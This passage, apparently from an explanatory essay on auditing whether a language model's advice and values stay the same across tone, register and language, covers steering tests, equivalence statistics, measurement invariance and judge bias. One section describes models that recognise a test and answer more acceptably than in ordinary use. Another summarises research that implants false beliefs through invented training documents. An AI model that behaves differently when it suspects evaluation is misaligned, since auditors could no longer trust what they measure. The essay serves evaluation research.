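The researchers also trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements, without giving the model a persona. These probes still classified uncontroversial statements well under both personas, although the accuracy of one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. Their outputs changed much more on controversial statements. For actions that conservatives usually defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. The probes had not changed, so the model must have represented the same statements differently.

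Since these prompts name a political side, following them involves changing judgments. The result is most useful to an auditor as a positive control, because it shows that the probes can detect a change of viewpoint. The next step would be to replace the political instruction with one that asks only for a casual tone. If the probe readings for controversial statements still changed, the instruction would have affected more than tone.

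### Steering both ways

Even a correctly measured right angle doesn't show that tone has no effect on values. A direction describes activations at one layer, and later layers can combine directions that start out separate. Suppose a model represents the risk of the bakery's lease on one coordinate and warmth on another, so that the two are exactly at right angles, and its later layers calculate

log-odds of warning the owner = 2 × risk − warmth.

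With risk at 1 and warmth at 0, the model warns the owner 88% of the time. If a developer raises warmth to 3, that drops to 27%. The warmer model gives worse advice even though it represents the risk exactly as before and the cosine between risk and warmth is still zero.

An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that tone and values are linked because their directions overlap. If they overlap only on a coordinate that later layers don't use, changing one would not affect the other. The tone direction may also need to be checked against more than one value direction. Gilg and colleagues found several preference directions at right angles to one another, all of which predicted the model's choices, so a tone direction could be perpendicular to one and overlap with another.

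A better test of independence is to intervene in both directions:

1. Calculate a tone direction from pairs of replies that give the same advice in different tones, and a value direction from replies in the same tone that weigh the owner's savings differently.
2. Steer along the tone direction at several strengths. Check that the tone changes, and measure how often the model advises against signing and what chance of trouble it states.
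3. Steer along the value direction at several strengths. Check that the advice changes, and have raters who don't know the purpose score the tone.
4. Repeat both with random directions of the same length, and check that the replies still make sense.

| Does steering tone change choices? | Does steering values change tone? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Tone and values are separate over the range tested |
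| Yes | No | Tone feeds into the decision, so a friendlier version may give worse advice |
| No | Yes | Values shape manner, but a developer can adjust tone without changing the advice |
| Yes | Yes | Each affects the other, both depend on something else, or the directions are mixtures |

The last row needs the most care because, if the directions mix tone with content, the auditor could attribute a change in content to tone. A developer can reduce this risk by first removing the overlap between the directions, as Du and colleagues did with sentiment, and then checking whether the effect remains.

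The random directions matter because steering a model strongly in any direction can disturb its decisions. Reblitz-Richardson re-examined an experiment in which steering Llama along a direction for harmfulness had appeared to reverse 23% of its replies. In the new run, that direction reversed none, while random directions of the same length reversed many of the borderline replies. Without random directions for comparison, an auditor could mistake general disruption for an effect of tone on values.

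Kozlowski and colleagues used the two-way design on word associations. They steered Llama along one pair of opposites, such as soft and hard, while asking it whether a word was closer to another pair, such as "good" or "bad". They tested every pairing of their 33 directions both ways. The cosines between directions correlated with the size of the side effects at 0.59 under the liberal persona and 0.74 under the conservative one. Squaring these correlations shows that the angles account for about 35% and 55% of the variation. An angle is therefore a reasonable guide to where side effects are likely, but it can't replace the experiment. The test was also limited to word associations, which are a much smaller matter than advice about a lease.

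Reblitz-Richardson provides part of one half of the test for tone and moral judgment. Removing the assistant-voice direction from OLMo-3 changed its decision on one of 100 harmful requests. Its accuracy on 120 moral questions fell from 74.2% to 72.5%, a difference of two answers. That is a good sign for separation, but with so few questions the experiment could easily have missed a change of several percentage points. The experiment also removed the model's usual voice rather than making it much warmer. In the bakery example, removing warmth from a neutral model would leave its advice sound, and only adding warmth would show that the owner no longer got the warning.

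## How to design an audit that separates style from values

To test whether a model's values stay the same when its style changes, an auditor must make most decisions before reading any replies. Suppose the model advises small businesses, and the auditor has a set of dilemmas like the one about the bakery's lease.

### The protocol, step by step

The auditor starts by writing down the commitment and what may vary around it. For example, the commitment might be that the model advises against signing an agreement whenever the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, whoever is asking. Greetings, jokes and length may vary. The auditor should also decide in advance how many dilemmas to use, how to treat refusals and how large a gap between registers to tolerate. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 models' survey answers with those of Lithuanian employees.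 They settled their analysis plan before querying any model and disclosed what they added afterwards.

Each dilemma then needs a matched pair of prompts, one casual and one formal, with the same facts, purpose and request. If writers always draft the formal version first, the casual rewrites may lose details, so half the pairs should start from a casual draft. People who don't know the purpose of the study can then check the pairs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had raters compare replies for content and for style on separate scales. They mixed in rephrased and random replies to check that the raters could use the scales. On similar scales, a good pair of prompts would score high for shared content and low for shared style.

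Every question should also appear in two directions, such as "Should I hold off?" and "Should I sign?". Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, did this with up to 105 moral stories, eight models and six languages. If A is the share of replies that advise holding off when the question mentions holding off, and B is the share when it mentions signing, then

judgment = (A + B) / 2 and answering habit = (A − B) / 2.

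If A is 70% and B is 90%, the model advises holding off 80% of the time and has a habit of −10 points, which is a preference for "no". Huang and colleagues found a preference for "no" in plain yes-or-no questions for every combination of model and language, averaging 11 points.

The auditor then has to confirm that the replies changed register, because a casual message doesn't guarantee a casual answer. If the model answers everyone in the same formal prose, the auditor learns nothing about what happens when its style changes. The auditor can measure register with Biber's 67 features, which combine into six dimensions. The first dimension runs from "involved" writing, such as conversation, to "informational" writing, such as a report. Nieth and colleagues found that the features become stable in texts of about 400 tokens. A four-line reply is much shorter than that, so the auditor should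 pool replies from many dilemmas. The auditor should leave hedges and modal verbs out of this check, since they can change the advice.

Some difference will appear even without a change of register. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compared the two halves of human-written English texts and found that the second halves averaged 1.5 points lower on the first dimension. The difference between casual and formal replies should therefore be clearly larger than the difference between two batches of formal replies. Other languages need their own measures; for Czech, Milička and colleagues used a different scheme with 137 features and eight dimensions.

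To measure repeat agreement, the auditor asks each version several times in fresh conversations. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) illustrates the need for this baseline. The study asked 18 models to pick the most important sentences in web documents, and scored agreement beyond what the sentences' position and length would produce. GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 against its own answers when the prompt was identical and 0.248 when it was reworded, so rewording reduced its agreement with itself by just 9%. Identical choices would have scored far higher, and without the repeat baseline an auditor could wrongly attribute the whole shortfall to rewording.

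Scorers should be blind to tone, which is difficult when they read the replies themselves. One solution is to have one person restate each reply's verdict, reasons, stated confidence and recommended action in plain sentences, and have another score only those sentences. Choices the model makes, such as the rent it enters in a first-year budget, are easier to score.

The positive control should show how small a difference the audit can detect as well as whether it detects a large one. The auditor can take a model told to encourage every founder and substitute its replies for the casual ones in one dilemma out of ten. If the ordinary model had always warned the owner in those dilemmas, agreement across registers should fall by about 10 points. As a negative control, the auditor can split the formal replies at random and treat the halves as two registers. The gap between them should be close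 to zero. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found an error in their own calculations because an early version showed agreement between a simple sentence-picking rule and random choices.

The audit also needs dilemmas, in both registers, in which the answer should change, such as the lease with the rent cut to 10% of sales. A model's answer might reflect the lower rent when the message is formal but not when it is casual.

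Finally, after settling every other decision, the auditor tests registers the audit has not yet used, such as transcribed voice notes or messages that mix Hindi and English. This checks whether the prompts and scoring work beyond the two original registers, since the auditor may have adjusted them until they worked for those two. Nakayashiki and Watanabe made a similar check with predictions they had fixed beforehand, using four models released after they finished their analysis.

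### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose an auditor uses 200 dilemmas. Two replies to the same version of a dilemma agree 94% of the time, and a casual and a formal reply agree 91% of the time. The difference is not significant on the usual test (p = 0.25), but this does not show that register has no effect.

That test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no gap. A small study rarely produces a surprising result, whether or not there is a gap. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of those conclusions were based on a non-significant result.

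An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of sameness. The auditor assumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, in one direction or the other, and tries to reject both possibilities. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that, at the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance. Treating the two agreement rates as independent, the interval is

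(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ is repeat agreement, p₂ is agreement across registers and n is the number of dilemmas. Let the tolerance be 5 points.

| Dilemmas | Gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 points | −1.3 to 7.3 points | The data don't show sameness or a difference |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 1.1 to 4.9 points | There is a real gap, and it is within the tolerance |

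With 1,000 dilemmas, the ordinary test also finds a significant difference (p = 0.01). The two results are compatible because a gap can be real but too small to matter.

The model passes only narrowly. If the true gap were 3 points, the model would have only about an even chance of passing an audit of 1,000 dilemmas, and the auditor would need about 2,100 dilemmas for an 80% chance. If register made no difference, about 390 dilemmas would be enough for an 80% chance.

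The two rates aren't independent, because they come from the same dilemmas. A dilemma that produces inconsistent replies within a register will often produce them across registers too. A paired test accounts for this. If the correlation between the two measures were 0.5, the interval for 1,000 dilemmas would narrow to 1.6–4.4 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reaches the same conclusions with paired and unpaired tests on the same material, though the two might give different results in a borderline case like this one.

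### What a five-point tolerance permits

The auditor has to choose the tolerance before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who saw the interval for 200 dilemmas could choose a tolerance of 7.5 points and declare the registers equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest tolerance that each of its results would pass, but treats this as evidence against larger effects, not as proof of equivalence. Similarly, the smaller bakery audit would support saying that the gap is probably no larger than 7.3 points.

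Other studies of language models have justified their margins by comparing them with other differences. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the differences between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7. With 1,000 dilemmas, the bakery model would pass at 5 and 7 points but fail at 3. With 200 dilemmas, it would fail at all three.

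For advice, it is better to work out what the tolerance would mean for the people who receive it. Suppose that in one dilemma the model warns formal writers with probability p and casual writers with probability q, and otherwise encourages them. If repeat agreement is the average over the two registers, then

repeat agreement − agreement across registers = (p − q)².

For example, if the model warns 90% of formal writers and 30% of casual ones, the gap is 0.6², or 36 points. The formula also shows that the true gap can't be negative, so only the upper end of the interval matters.

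An average gap of 5 points could mean that the model gives opposite advice in one dilemma out of 20. It could also mean that in one dilemma out of five the model always warns formal writers but warns casual writers only half the time (0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05). The overall warning rate for casual writers would then be 10 points lower, twice the gap. The auditor should therefore also compare the warning rates directly, with a separate tolerance. No statistical test can decide whether it is acceptable for one client in 20 to get the opposite advice, because that depends on what those clients stand to lose.

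### Comparing scores between languages

When an audit compares languages, the questions themselves may work differently in each. Psychologists have the same problem with translated questionnaires. They call a questionnaire measurement invariant if people with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies this definition to language models. In a simple version of the underlying theory, each answer on a rating scale is

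answer = intercept + loading × value + noise,

where the loading is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and the intercept is where the answer starts when the value is zero. Psychologists test for invariance in stages, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What has to match | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Treating the questions as measures of the same value |
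| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing changes and relationships |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing average scores |

Suppose a model's candour is 6 in both English and Hindi, and its score in each language is an intercept plus its candour multiplied by a loading of 0.5. If the intercept is 1 in English and 1.5 in Hindi, the model will score 4 in English and 4.5 in Hindi, although it is equally candid in both. If a warm system prompt lowers its candour to 4, both scores fall by one point, so an auditor can still compare the prompt's effect across the two languages. If the Hindi loading were 0.25, that comparison would fail too, because the same loss of candour would lower the Hindi score by only half a point.

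Questionnaires for people pass these tests only sometimes. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) finds loadings and intercepts similar enough to compare average scores in English and Chinese. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of support for military AI, finds metric but not scalar invariance for a single overall scale, so differences between national averages may partly reflect the questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports a warning that values from the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. That weakens comparisons between a model's answers and national averages, such as Pourdavood's.

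Didenko and colleagues note that Christian Welzel, who created the index of emancipative values they adapted, rejects strict invariance as a requirement, while another analysis found that the index lacks invariance across countries. An auditor could accept a looser standard for a rough ranking of models, but a claim that one model is less candid in Hindi depends on comparing averages.

### What happens when language models take the tests

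Researchers have applied measurement invariance to language models since at least 2023, when *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* set out the method. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an early test in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five personality traits found in people. The usual measure of internal consistency still looked acceptable, because a model that agrees with everything is answering consistently.

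*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reports the same problem in a much larger sample. The researchers gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire with opposed items such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree more with the first kind of item tend to agree less with the second, but models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. A general tendency to choose high or low numbers accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

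Those percentages, 81% to 90%, describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's answer is bias. If developers train models to have similar personalities, the models will differ mainly in their answering habits. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every question. The result is still a serious warning for comparisons between languages. A model that tends to agree more in Italian than in German has a different intercept in each language, so its average scores will differ even if its values don't.

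Other studies have tested invariance between groups of simulated people. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared men and women simulated by a language model. Requiring equal loadings barely changed how well the statistical model fitted the data, but requiring equal intercepts lowered one standard index of fit by 0.021. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) treats a change of more than 0.01 as a failure.

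None of these studies tests whether one model's values are comparable in two languages. This is hard to test because the analysis needs many respondents who differ in the value being measured. A single model asked the same questions a thousand times is closer to one respondent whose answers are recorded with random error.

One possible solution is to use many models as respondents. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 models on translated questions in mathematics and general knowledge. It estimated how difficult each question was in each language, then checked whether some questions became harder or easier than the overall effect of the language would explain. The order of difficulty was moderately stable across languages, and the instability came from particular questions. An auditor could use the same method to find dilemmas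 where models' answers change in Hindi by more than the overall effect of the language would explain.

Deleting those dilemmas automatically would be a mistake. If most models learn from the same state media, they may all judge a government more favourably in one language. The method would then flag the dilemmas about that government as faulty, and deleting them would remove the evidence of a real difference. A bilingual reader should inspect each flagged dilemma and remove it only if the translation is at fault. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models' answers differed by an average of 0.26 points per question between Lithuanian and English, but a difference like that could come from either the translation or the model.

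### Judges that respond to length or tone

Most audits are too large for people to score every reply, so another model does it. A model judge may credit a long reply with thoroughness or mistake a friendly reply for an encouraging one. Subasic and colleagues compared individual model judges with human raters of conversations and found the judges unreliable, although combining several signals improved the correlation with human ratings by about 30%.

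It helps to ask the judge a narrow question. Huang and colleagues asked which of two opposite propositions a reply asserted, not how harsh or sensible it was, and included options for replies that took both sides or neither. Native readers agreed with the judge on 95.5% of 400 replies in four languages, and none of the disagreements involved opposite verdicts.

Scoring replies by a simpler rule, using only the first word, can be much less accurate. After a negative question such as "Wasn't what he did wrong?", "yes" can mean that it was wrong or that it wasn't, depending on the language and the model. The first word conflicted with the judge's reading of the sentence in 31.3% of replies to such questions, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. An auditor who counted the word "yes" would have recorded many of these conflicts as changes of judgment.

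The best check is an invariance test on the judge. The auditor writes the same advice in four versions (short and warm, short and curt, long and warm, long and curt) and checks that the judge gives them all the same verdict. If the judge classifies the warm versions as encouragement more often than the curt ones, that difference could account for some or all of the gap between registers.

Random errors by the judge make a model look more consistent across registers than it is. If a judge reverses a fraction e of verdicts at random, the measured gap shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e)². With 5% of verdicts reversed, a true gap of 6 points would appear as 4.9 and fall within a tolerance of 5 points.

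### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may give answers that an examiner would approve of. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models avoid expressing less admired values, such as hedonism, when researchers ask directly, but express them in response to indirect prompts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which models gave more socially desirable answers as they answered more questions. The shift reached 1.2 standard deviations and was larger in more capable models.

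A comparison of formal and casual prompts can be distorted if the model recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises both versions as a test, it may give careful advice in both and still treat casual writers worse in ordinary use. If only the formal version looks like a test, the model may answer it more carefully for that reason, and the auditor will wrongly attribute the difference to register.

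To separate these effects, the auditor can vary register and resemblance to a test independently. Some formal messages would include details typical of a real enquiry, such as an attached rent schedule and a question about parking, and some casual ones would offer a list of answers to choose from. If the gap depends on whether a message lists answers, the model is probably responding to the test. The auditor should also put each dilemma in a separate conversation, since a long run of questions makes the purpose easier to guess. The model may still recognise the test, so the auditor should compare the results with anonymised real conversations where possible.

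### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers. In the Google DeepMind study *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as a user's mistaken opinion. The training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic and better at resisting attempts to get round its safety rules.

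This is a reasonable way to fix a model that gives good advice in one register and bad advice in another, but it assumes that the model already behaves well without the cue. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore information that matters, and that the method could make a model consistently unsafe if it behaves badly without the cue. For example, if a developer used the cheerful reply to the casual bakery owner as the example for both registers, formal writers would get the bad advice too.

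If a model has been trained to answer consistently across certain registers, agreement across them shows mainly that the training worked. The auditor should ask the developer which variations the training covered and rely more on registers it left out. Dilemmas in which the answer should change also become more important, because a model that has learned to ignore too much will miss relevant differences, such as a lower rent when the question is whether to sign a lease. The auditor should also check the model's advice against an outside standard, such as whether signing would be profitable on average.

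### How deep a commitment goes

Even sound, consistent advice may reflect a shallow habit that disappears when someone argues with the model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) develops tests of how deeply a model holds a belief, using implanted false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The paper compares three ways of implanting a claim in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: stating it in a prompt, editing the weights associated with the fact, and fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents that treat the claim as true.

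They first tested whether the belief affected related tasks by asking the model, without mentioning the claim, to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's equipment budget. They then challenged the belief by telling the model it had been trained on something false, asking it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used probes to see whether the model's activations represented the claim as true.

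The prompted models used the false claims in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Editing the weights mostly failed to produce beliefs that carried over to other tasks. The models trained on invented documents usually applied the claims widely and defended them in debate, but they were less firm on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

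An auditor can adapt these tests to a value such as putting the bakery owner's savings ahead of their mood. To see how widely the model applies this value, the auditor could ask for a guide for new business advisers or a spreadsheet that tells owners whether they can afford a lease, and check how each one treats the rent. To apply pressure, the auditor could write as the owner and say that friends have been much more supportive, or insist over several messages that optimism is what a new business needs. Running these tests in both registers may reveal a difference that the first replies don't show. For example, a model might warn both owners at first, then hold its position with the formal writer but back down as soon as the casual one sounds disappointed.

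The auditor should include good arguments as well as bad ones, because a model should sometimes change its answer. If the landlord offers to cut the rent, a model that still says no is being stubborn. Slocum and colleagues could treat any retreat from the false claim as a sign of a shallow belief, because they knew the claim was false and wanted to know how firmly they had implanted it. They studied isolated facts and say that implanting normative beliefs may be a different problem.

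An auditor with access to the model's activations could also run the two-way steering test for tone and values. A probe alone would not be enough, because in the study of implanted beliefs, the standard probes classified most of the prompted claims as true even though the models often abandoned those claims when challenged.
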